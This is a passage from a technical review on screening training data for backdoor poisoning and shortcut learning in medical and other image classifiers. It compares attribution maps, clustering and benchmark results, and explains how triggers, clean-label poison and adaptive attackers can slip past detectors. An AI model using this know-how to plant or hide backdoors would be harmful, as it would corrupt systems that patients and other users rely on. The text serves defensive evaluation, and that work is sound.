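The shortcuts so far appear in only some images. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied one that affects every image. Skull-stripping is a routine step that removes everything outside the brain from an MRI scan. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of people without it, matched by age and sex. Average accuracy was 81.6% with skull-stripping and 71.1% without.

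They then made every point in the scans black or white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. Accuracy on these black-and-white scans stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%, depending on the brightness threshold, so the network could do nearly as well from shapes alone. In the LRP maps, most of the relevance was at the boundary of the brain, where skull-stripping creates a sharp edge.

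It is debatable whether this is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume in diagnosis, so the outline contains real evidence. But when the researchers tested the networks on scans from their own hospital's studies, accuracy fell to 72.9% with skull-stripping and stayed about the same without it, at 72.3%. They found that skull-stripping introduced a systematic difference in measured brain volume between the original scans and their own, which may explain some of the drop.

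Tinauer and colleagues also applied SpRAy to the LRP maps. They trained on eight versions of the data, with and without skull-stripping and at different brightness thresholds. The maps grouped by diagnosis in only one version, which kept the skull and used the highest threshold. One of those groups had relevance on the skull, where signs of Alzheimer's disease are not expected.

SpRAy did not isolate the brain outline as a separate cluster of suspicious scans. This is unsurprising because skull-stripping affects every scan, and SpRAy finds groups that differ from one another. Comparing networks trained on differently processed scans exposed the problem instead. A screener could make the same comparison before blaming an attacker for a pattern that appears in every heatmap.

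### How well the maps locate disease

A reviewer needs to know what an ordinary heatmap looks like to recognise an odd one. The most detailed test of ordinary heatmaps on chest radiographs comes from *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020). It compared eight attribution methods on two datasets, one with outlines of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and the other with boxes around signs of pneumonia.

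Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the marked area, averaged over thresholds. As a simple baseline, they averaged all the outlines or boxes from the training and validation images into a single map and used it for every patient.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
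| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst attribution method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, was significantly better on either dataset than the average map, which is the same for every patient. XRAI scores whole regions of the image.

Arun and colleagues then checked whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the old. A method passed if its new and old maps differed at least as much as the maps of two different images. Only Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. XRAI failed on both, so some of its apparent accuracy may come from the structure of the image rather than from what the network had learned.

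Finally, they trained the same network twice and compared the two versions' maps of the same radiographs, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared structure. On the pneumothorax images, XRAI scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps of noisy copies of an image, scored 0.176. Two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. Attribution maps from networks with different designs were usually even less similar, with XRAI's score falling to 0.487.

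These results date from 2020, and the researchers used older networks, but later tests have not been much more encouraging. In Wienholt and colleagues' 2026 study, Grad-CAM had an average hit rate of 0.376, where a hit means that the brightest point of the map lies inside the area that radiologists outlined. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, cites a test in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on a similar measure for breast lesions. None of the review's 14 studies tested whether explanations helped people read the images better. Sun and colleagues had found a similar gap in research on COVID-19 radiographs, where only 8 of 55 applications included a check by human experts.

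Maps that perform poorly on disease could still find a trigger. Signs of disease can be faint and spread out, while a trigger is often small and has a sharp edge. A network may also correctly use evidence outside the outlined area of disease. Wienholt and colleagues also warn that a map can match the outline of a disease and still be a bad explanation, if the network made its prediction for another reason.

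Unstable maps make screening harder because the maps of clean images may differ for no medical reason. One possible remedy is to train several networks and keep only the bright regions that recur across their maps. A trigger should recur because every network has learned it, but a pen mark that correlates with a diagnosis would recur too. None of these studies tested this idea on poisoned data.

### A model that adds up patches

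Wienholt and colleagues propose MedicalPatchNet, a network whose maps need no separate attribution method. It divides a radiograph into 64 square patches, scores each one independently and averages the scores. The scores form the heatmap, so the map shows exactly how much each patch contributed. After training on 223,414 radiographs, the network had a diagnostic AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network of the same kind. Its hit rate was 0.485, better than Grad-CAM's but still below one half.

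The averaging could make a small trigger conspicuous. Suppose each of the 64 patches in a healthy radiograph scores −2 for pneumonia, and the network predicts the disease when the average is above 0. A trigger inside one patch would have to raise that patch's score above 126 to outweigh the other 63, so the attack would fail or the patch would stand out. A trigger spread over the whole image would need to add only a little more than 2 to each patch, so none would stand out. Wienholt and colleagues evaluated the network on diagnosing and locating disease, but its usefulness against poisoning has yet to be tested.

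### Deciding whether a mark is an attack

The staff who take the images are often the best people to recognise an ordinary mark. A radiographer knows which letters the hospital puts on its films, and a dermatologist knows why a colleague circled a mole. An engineer who sees only the heatmap may not know either. But recognising a mark as ordinary does not rule out poisoning, because an attacker can use ordinary marks as the trigger and change only the labels, as in the skin experiment.

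The next step is to check the labels. A radiologist can look at a brain scan again and see whether it shows a tumour. Skin lesions are harder to check because melanomas and harmless moles can look very similar, so the reviewer may need the biopsy report. Exposing the attack may then depend on whoever keeps the original medical records. Comparing the labels of 335 photographs with those records would be manageable and would reveal 294 false labels.

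Knowing where the images came from also helps, because the reviewer then knows whom to ask about a mark, but it does not prove that the mark is harmless. A mark that appears only in one hospital's images may reflect that hospital's normal practice, or it may come from a malicious contributor, whose poisoned images would also arrive from a single source.

If the labels are correct, the reviewer may never find out whether someone planted the mark. For patient safety, the mark's origin may matter less than its effect on the diagnosis, which the reviewer can test by inserting or removing the mark.

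A trigger would be harder to notice if it lay over the anatomy that the target disease affects. In Nwadike and colleagues' example, the bright area moved from the lungs to the breastbone, which could make a radiologist suspicious of a diagnosis of lung disease. If the target disease were an enlarged heart and the trigger lay over the heart, the reviewer would expect a bright area there even from a correct diagnosis, and Grad-CAM is too coarse to separate a few pixels from the organ beneath them. The reviewer would have to ignore the heatmap and judge whether the heart is enlarged. Nwadike and colleagues did not test triggers in such places, which they say would require clinical expertise.

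Flagging every image whose heatmap is brightest outside the diseased area would miss the trigger on the heart. At Grad-CAM's hit rate in the 2026 radiograph test, it would also flag about 62% of correctly labelled images of disease.

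## Whether explanations reveal a trigger nobody is looking for

In most of the clinical studies, the people who judged the heatmaps had chosen the trigger themselves, but a defender doesn't know where to look. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to recordings of emotional speech, trained a classifier on them and computed which moments of each recording influenced it most. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and the researchers conclude that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it. But the explanations also assigned the cough some importance for a classifier trained on the original recordings, so a developer with only one classifier would have to judge how much importance is suspicious.

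### Three planted signals and three kinds of explanation

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests explanations on signals that the user does not know about. Its motivating example is an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the radiographs.

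They used hand radiographs in five age categories, knee radiographs with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, they added one signal to the training images of a single class and left the labels correct. The signal was a tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many the model then assigned to the chosen class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

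They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- Attribution maps came from gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.
- TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images, such as radiographs with tags.
- Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a given test image.

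The researchers compared attribution maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. The unknown-signal measure compares the spurious and normal models' maps of images without the signal. If these look alike, a reviewer who never sees the signal has no reason to suspect the spurious model. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of images with the signal, and a variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

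The table shows the results for hand radiographs.

| Signal and measure | Better if | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
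| Blur, known signal | High | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | Low | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | Low | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well to someone who knew about it, but they hardly showed the blur even to someone who knew to look for it. The blur result is less certain than it looks, because a table in the paper's appendix gives much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same comparison on blurred hand radiographs.

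Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. Guided backpropagation supports this, because its maps of ordinary images looked much the same for both models. The other three methods support it less directly. Their values below 0.4 mean that the two models' maps looked quite different, which would help a reviewer only if maps from two normal models were more alike. None of the measures compares two normal models, but Arun and colleagues' work on chest radiographs suggests that their maps might not be more alike, because retraining the same network changed its SmoothGrad maps almost completely.

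When the researchers tested for each signal, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results did not differ significantly between normal and spurious models. Influence functions ranked training images with the signal highly only when the test image also contained it. Both methods therefore require the user to think of the signal first.

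### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
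|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the spurious model, and only when they had been warned. Even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps rated the spurious model lower than the normal one, at 3 compared with 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hesitant engineer might still deploy the model. Participants also judged whole models, which is a different task from finding poisoned images.

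### Why a map can highlight a signal the model does not use

The false-alarm results were worst for the dog photographs. With gradient saliency, the normal model's maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model was defective.

One reason is that a feature can affect the score without deciding the prediction. Suppose 100 bone pixels each add 0.05 points to the score of the correct class, and ten tag pixels each add 0.1. The bones contribute 5 points and the tag only 1. If the correct class leads by 3 points, removing the tag cannot change the prediction. Yet each tag pixel is twice as bright in the map as a bone pixel, so a reviewer notices the tag. An unfamiliar object may have such a small effect because the model has rarely seen one. The audio researchers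 explain the importance of the cough in their clean model this way.

Some attribution maps also depend more on the image than on the model. Guided backpropagation, for example, tends to trace contours, so it may highlight a printed tag just because the tag has sharp edges. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on a benchmark with planted triggers. Most struggled to locate a trigger better than a simple edge detector, which does not use the model.

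The similarity measure may also account for part of the problem. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied Adebayo and colleagues' measures to heatmaps of pure noise and got a false-alarm value of 0.996, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images. The results probably differ because SSIM depends on the assumed range of pixel values. The values from the two papers are not comparable.

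### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo and colleagues replace the human reviewer with a classifier. They train many models with and without a spurious signal, compute explanations of their predictions, and train the classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on models and images it did not see during training, where 50% is chance.

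The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss ℓ, measured in bits, is

ℓ = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from the two kinds of model. If both kinds produce the same explanations equally often, D is 0 and the loss is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If their explanations never overlap, D is 1 and the loss is 0. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal and their loss is hard to estimate, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

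The experiments used two collections of artificial images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered solid objects). The signals were a small square, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image. For each signal, there were 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier was trained on 70 of each and tested on the other 30. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients. The last column covers images that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class associated with it.

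| Dataset and signal | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Concepts | Heatmaps, unrelated images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% | 98.4% |

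The last column is the most surprising. On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always detected that a model relied on a signal, even though the heatmap was of an image unrelated to that signal. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would help a person do the same.

Their conclusion is more favourable than Adebayo and colleagues' mainly because they measure whether the heatmaps contain information about the signal, not whether a person would notice it. They agree that people often would miss it. The artificial images may also have helped, since they vary much less than radiographs or photographs.

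The classifier was also trained on 70 models that relied on the same signal it had to detect, although it was not given the signal's location. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such models. The defender could plant various triggers in clean data and train a classifier on the resulting models, but the scores do not show whether a classifier trained on models that rely on squares would recognise one that relies on stripes.

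### Making the comparison without a clean model

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, need only clean models for comparison. They trained 12 clean ImageNet networks that differed only in their random seeds, and gave each explanation from a suspect model the score

A = (average distance to the clean models' explanations) / (average distance between the clean models' explanations)

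If a suspect heatmap is 0.6 away from the clean ones on average, and the clean ones are 0.4 away from each other, A is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Dividing by the distance between clean heatmaps accounts for the ordinary variation between networks, which Adebayo and colleagues' measures leave out.

Denain and Steinhardt flagged a model if its average score on 50 ordinary images was higher than every clean model's. Of six backdoored models, guided backpropagation flagged four, Grad-CAM three and Integrated Gradients one. The score was much better at picking out individual images with the trigger, a task close to screening training data. All four attribution methods they tested had AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00 on that task.

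The clean models are hard to obtain. A small set of trusted clean data is only enough to train a weak model, whose attribution maps might differ from the suspect model's just because it is weak. A public model could work if it performs the same task and has no backdoors. In a competition to identify four secret triggers in an image classifier, both entries that found all four used a benign model for comparison (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*).

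If the data comes from several contributors, the defender could leave out one contributor at a time and train a model on the rest. If only one contributor is malicious, one of these models would be clean, and its maps of the poisoned images should differ from the other models' maps. This takes one training run per contributor and fails if two contributors use the same trigger.

Random subsets are less useful for this purpose. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, trained 100,000 models on random halves of a CIFAR-10 dataset in which 500 images had a small red square and a false label. They measured a feature's strength by how much one more training image with that feature changes the models' output on images that have it, and assumed the backdoor is the strongest feature. Their method needs no clean model. But each half would contain 250 poisoned images,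 give or take a couple of dozen, so nearly every model would have learned the backdoor, and the models' heatmaps would probably all show it.

SpRAy avoids the problem by comparing images instead of models. The clean images in a class serve as the reference for the poisoned ones, as long as the trigger is not in most of the class's images.

### From spurious signals to backdoors

Adding one of Adebayo and colleagues' signals to an image usually changed the prediction, so the signals were not weak. But the images kept their correct labels, so the setup most resembles clean-label poisoning. A trigger paired with false labels should be easier to see in an attribution map, because it has to override the rest of the image.

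Denain and Steinhardt's results fit this explanation. They also trained models on images with the number of the correct class printed in the corner. AUROC for detecting images with these numbers ranged from 0.42 to 0.85, compared with at least 0.94 for the backdoors. The gap does not depend only on how much a model relies on the feature. Integrated Gradients had its worst result, 0.42, when every training image had a number, possibly because this model also behaved abnormally on images without one, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

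Screening is also easier than the engineer's task because a suspect training set contains the poisoned images, whereas the unknown-signal measure assumes that she sees only images without the signal. A person who looks at 50 random heatmaps from a dataset with 1% poisoning still has a 61% chance of seeing none from a poisoned image. A program can avoid this by processing every heatmap. It can also compute each map for the image's own label, which for a poisoned image is the target class. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this combination of an image with the signal and a map for the class that the signal supports.

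Even with these advantages, triggers still overlap with natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the training data without changing the labels, and adding hats to other images then pushed the model's predictions towards "cat". They argue that such a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most planted backdoors have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

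A trusted clean set from an independent source can help separate triggers from natural shortcuts. Delzer and Bender point out that natural shortcuts often occur in validation and test data as well as in training data. A highlighted pattern that is common in the suspect images but absent from the trusted ones is therefore more likely to be a trigger, although it could be a shortcut found in only one source.

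### Which screens still depend on a person noticing the trigger

SentiNet, Cognitive Distillation and the activation-based detectors flag images without anyone noticing a trigger. But each relies on an assumption, such as that the trigger still works when pasted onto other images. Khaddaj and colleagues stress that every defence needs some such assumption and fails when an attack violates it. Models can also be trained so that their attribution maps do not show the trigger. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag are among the researchers who have proposed defences against this, in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024).

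The problem can recur when a person reviews the flagged images. The reviewer can identify a poisoned image by its false label, but if the labels are correct, they have to recognise the trigger and are in much the same position as the people in the user study.

SpRAy requires a person earlier in the process to decide which groups of heatmaps are suspicious. Clustering network traffic by feature contributions also requires a person at that stage to decide which clusters are suspicious.

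Segmentation can replace some of this judgement, but it may miss the trigger. A method that Adebayo and colleagues tried, which divides images into segments and tests each one as a concept, isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. TRIM removes one segment at a time, so it could also miss triggers that segmentation fails to isolate.

Some recent systems try to name the suspicious feature in words, such as "cough", so that a reviewer does not have to spot it in a heatmap. The pipeline in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for concepts that recur across many explanations. It clearly described three of the four planted shortcuts that the classifiers had learned, but it described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models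 without a shortcut.

*UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar idea to text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a true-or-false test that a program can run on every text. This method would suit a trigger such as an unusual sentence structure, which word scores can miss. However, the language model has to propose the right pattern, and it may miss a trigger that appears in only a few of the texts it reads.

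## Measuring detectors against known attacks

Researchers usually test a screen on attacks they carry out themselves, so they know which samples are poisoned and what the trigger looks like. This lets them ask three separate questions, which detection papers often merge.

| Question | Usual measure | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map cover the trigger? | Overlap with the true trigger region | Where the trigger is |
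| Does the score separate poisoned from clean samples? | AUROC, with true and false positive rates | Which samples are poisoned |
| Does removing the flagged samples disable the backdoor? | Attack success rate after retraining | How to add the trigger to test images |

A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the others. A map may cover the trigger in every poisoned radiograph but highlight pen marks just as brightly in clean ones, in which case no score based on brightness can separate the two sets. A detector that catches 95% of the poisoned samples may still leave enough of them for a new model to learn the backdoor.

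### Planted triggers as ground truth

Testers can plant a trigger and check whether an attribution map highlights it, as Sun and colleagues did with chest radiographs. Suppose a network recognises a harvester in a field but answers "tench", a fish, when someone adds a yellow square to the image. A correct map should highlight the square. In one example from *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020), the map highlighted the hay instead.

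Lin and colleagues turned this idea into a systematic test of attribution methods, three years before Sun and colleagues. They poisoned three standard ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) to make 36 backdoored models. Half of the models had one target class, and their trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, each with a trigger that differed from the others in texture, colour or shape.

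The researchers ran an edge detector on each map and drew the smallest box containing all the edges. They measured the intersection over union of this box and a box around the trigger. They also filled the box around the edges with pixels from the clean original and counted how often the model then gave the correct answer, which they call the recovering rate. A third measure, the recovering difference, is roughly the share of pixels that still differ from the original after this repair. The averages below are calculated from their results for the 36 models.

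| Method | Intersection over union | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 70% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 68% |
| Gradient saliency | 0.44 | 76% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 72% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 77% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 89% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 64% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. LIME has the best recovering rate but comes second to last on overlap, which would make sense if its boxes are often too large. A box around an entire 224×224 image has an intersection over union of only 0.008 with a 20×20 trigger, yet filling it with clean pixels restores the image perfectly. A map can therefore have a high recovering rate without being precise, and the recovering difference has the same weakness.

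Overlap can also underrate a good map. Lin and colleagues point out in the version published in 2021 that a model may rely on only part of the trigger, and a map that highlights just that part will get a low score. In one AlexNet example, the box covered almost all of a small trigger, but the few pixels outside it were enough to keep the false prediction.

Some of the 36 results are based on very few images. The researchers drew 100 test images and used only those that the model classified correctly without the trigger and misclassified with it. For one VGG-16 model, every recovering rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that only four images qualified.

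### The 2024 benchmark and its criticism of earlier tests

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for a test of attribution maps. The test should leave the model unchanged, use images similar to the training data, have a correct answer to compare with, and use a measure that responds to small changes in the map. Deletion curves fail the second requirement because a photograph with half its pixels blanked out doesn't resemble the training data. Retraining the model on such images solves that problem but violates the first requirement, since it changes the model.

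The BackX paper objects that the test by Lin and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction, and that overlap between regions is too crude a measure. It gives its own benchmark, BackX, 3.5 points out of 4 and no earlier benchmark more than 3, though the criteria are also the paper's own.

BackX works with individual pixels instead of boxes. It takes the k% of pixels with the highest attribution in a poisoned image and replaces them with the same pixels from the clean original. One measure, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the replaced ones. Another shows how much of the trigger's effect on the target class remains:

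(score after repair − score on clean image) / (score on poisoned image − score on clean image)

Suppose the score for the target class, "speed limit", is 2 on a clean stop sign, 12 with a sticker and 5 after the repair. The remaining effect is (5 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.3, so the repair has removed 70% of the trigger's effect on that score. BackX also measures how far the true class's score recovers. If "stop" scores 9 on the clean sign, 3 with the sticker and 6 after the repair, it has regained half of the 6 points it lost. All nine attribution methods in the study were better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the true class's.

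The study used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, with two kinds of trigger: a watermark blended into the image, and ISSBA, which adds a different invisible pattern to each image. With the watermark, methods based on plain gradients did best on CIFAR-10. Integrated Gradients and related methods did best on GTSRB and were more consistent across datasets. Both groups generally beat Grad-CAM. The study didn't include LIME, occlusion or LRP, so it neither confirms nor refutes LIME's first place in the earlier test.

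The ranking also depends on settings. Gradient saliency located the trigger better when the researchers ignored the sign of each value, and Grad-CAM did better when they applied it to the model's probabilities instead of its raw class scores. They found these settings by testing against known triggers, which a defender facing an unknown trigger cannot do.

Trigger recall hardly depended on how visible the trigger was or how many images were poisoned. The CIFAR-10 results don't contradict the evidence that weaker backdoors are harder to detect, because that part of the study included no weak backdoors. The attack succeeded there at least 97.5% of the time at every visibility and poisoning rate.

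Diffuse triggers are a problem for this kind of test. The researchers dropped ISSBA on ImageNet because replacing randomly chosen pixels also disabled the trigger, so a random map would have scored well. Overlap also fails when the trigger covers the whole image, because every highlighted pixel then lies inside it.

Both benchmarks compute maps only for images that contain a trigger. They can help a defender choose an attribution method, but the defender can't use them to estimate how many clean images a detector would flag.

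### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Measuring how well a detector separates poisoned samples from clean ones requires scores for both. AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on a threshold, but a defender has to pick one, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the chosen threshold.

Suppose detector A scores 90% of the poisoned samples above every clean one and cannot distinguish the other 10% from clean samples. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detector B scores every poisoned sample above 95% of the clean ones but below the remaining 5%, so its AUROC is also 0.95. If the defender can accept a false positive rate of 1%, A catches about 90% of the poisoned samples and B catches none.

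A test should report the true positive rate (the share of poisoned samples caught) at a false positive rate a defender could accept.

### Why rare poison produces many false flags

Whether a false positive rate is acceptable depends on how rare the poison is. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 images, 1% of them poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned images at a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 950 of the 1,000 poisoned images and 4,950 of the 99,000 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, is 950/5,900, or about 16%. In general,

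precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the poisoning rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The table applies the formula to the same dataset at other rates, always with 95% of the poison detected.

| Poisoning rate | False positive rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision | Poisoned images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0 | 5,000 | 0% | 0 |
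| 0.1% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% | 5 |
| 1% | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 50 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 950 | 495 | 66% | 50 |
| 5% | 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% | 250 |
| 15% | 5% | 14,250 | 4,250 | 77% | 750 |

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% raises precision from 16% to about 66%. A reviewer would have 1,445 images to check instead of 5,900. The detector would still miss the same 50 poisoned images.

Precision also rises with the poisoning rate, even though the detector is no better. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) measures precision at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. Precision measured at these rates would be far too high an estimate for a dataset with 0.1% poison.

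"False positive" percentages can also confuse readers, because they may be shares of the removed images rather than of all clean images, as is usual for a false positive rate. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for removing triggerless clean-label poison. On CIFAR-10, the method found more than 480 of 500 poisoned images and removed between 769 and 995 images in total, of which 35.4% to 50.8% were false positives. As a share of all clean images, that is only about 0.5% to 1%.

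### Is the remaining poison enough for a backdoor?

The 50 images left in the example might be enough to implant the backdoor. In the BackX study, poisoning 0.1% of CIFAR-10, which is 50 of its 50,000 training images, gave an attack success rate of 97.5%. Poisoning 0.1% of GTSRB gave 74.5%. When 0.5% of the images were poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on both datasets.

But the comparison is rough, because the 50 poisoned images left after the flagged ones are removed make up about 0.05% of the example dataset, half the lowest rate in the study. A different trigger may also need more examples. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, the 57 poisoned images left in CIFAR-10 were too few to create a working backdoor.

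The images that a detector misses are also not a random sample, and may be the ones in which the trigger influenced the model least. Such images might do little to teach a new model the backdoor, but an attacker who expects a screen can poison more images to make up for the losses. The only way to find out whether the backdoor survives is to remove the flagged images, train a new model and add the trigger to test images.

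The result should be compared with those from two models, one trained on the full poisoned dataset and one trained on clean data. The clean model is necessary because even it sometimes assigns a triggered image to the target class. This happened 0.8% of the time with the BackX trigger on CIFAR-10.

Clean accuracy matters too, since a model that never predicts the target class has an attack success rate of zero. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *SoK*, their review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. On CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poisoning, a defence called AIBD lowered average attack success to 0.0%, but the models then classified only 3.5% of clean images correctly.

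A method can also find few of the poisoned samples and still make training safer. Meta-Sift, which looks for a clean subset of the data, found at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images in the *SAGE* tests. In Abad and colleagues' ImageNet tests, which used different attacks, average attack success after Meta-Sift was at most 1.4%, with clean accuracy of about 71%. Someone who looked only at detection rates might reject a method that can disable a backdoor.

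### What the 2025 review found

Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Most papers tested against one to five attacks. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, while clean-label attacks were rare, and none of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021.

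About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to evade it. The review's introduction describes tests against such attackers as almost absent, which seems to conflict with that figure. Only nine papers measured how well hidden the attacks were. Most of the papers reviewed did not discuss what the defence does when there is no backdoor.

The researchers then compared about 15 defences themselves, using five attacks, four network designs and poisoning rates from 0% to 20%. They did not test SpRAy, SentiNet or Cognitive Distillation, but their results show that a defence's effect on accuracy can depend heavily on the dataset. Without any poison or defence, the networks classified about 80% of CIFAR-100 images correctly on average. After Meta-Sift, this fell to 12.6%, but Meta-Sift caused no such loss on ImageNet.

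Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates some of them. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger may have no better settings to use. The researchers also repeated one BadNets experiment ten times with 0.5% poisoning. Across the runs, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

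Figures from separate papers are hard to compare because their set-ups differ. Activation clustering caught no poisoned images in ten of Yuan and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, but *RPP* (2026), a paper on detection in unbalanced datasets, reports that the same method caught 97.8% of the poisoned images for BadNets and at least 88% for three other attacks. Part of the gap may be due to a difference in how much of the target class was poisoned.

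The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In the *RPP* comparison, activation clustering beat a detector called ASSET on BadNets: it caught more of the poisoned images and had fewer false positives. On Narcissus, a clean-label attack, ASSET caught 92.1% of the poisoned images and clustering only 9.3%. Clustering also flagged 26.7% of the clean images, so it did worse than random flagging.

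### What a fair test would include

A fair test would start with unpoisoned control sets, because most datasets that people screen may contain no backdoor. Yang and colleagues ran their detector, SCR, on three clean training sets, and it flagged nothing. That is encouraging, but a detector that raised a false alarm on half of all clean datasets would still pass three tests one time in eight. Several runs per dataset would give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate.

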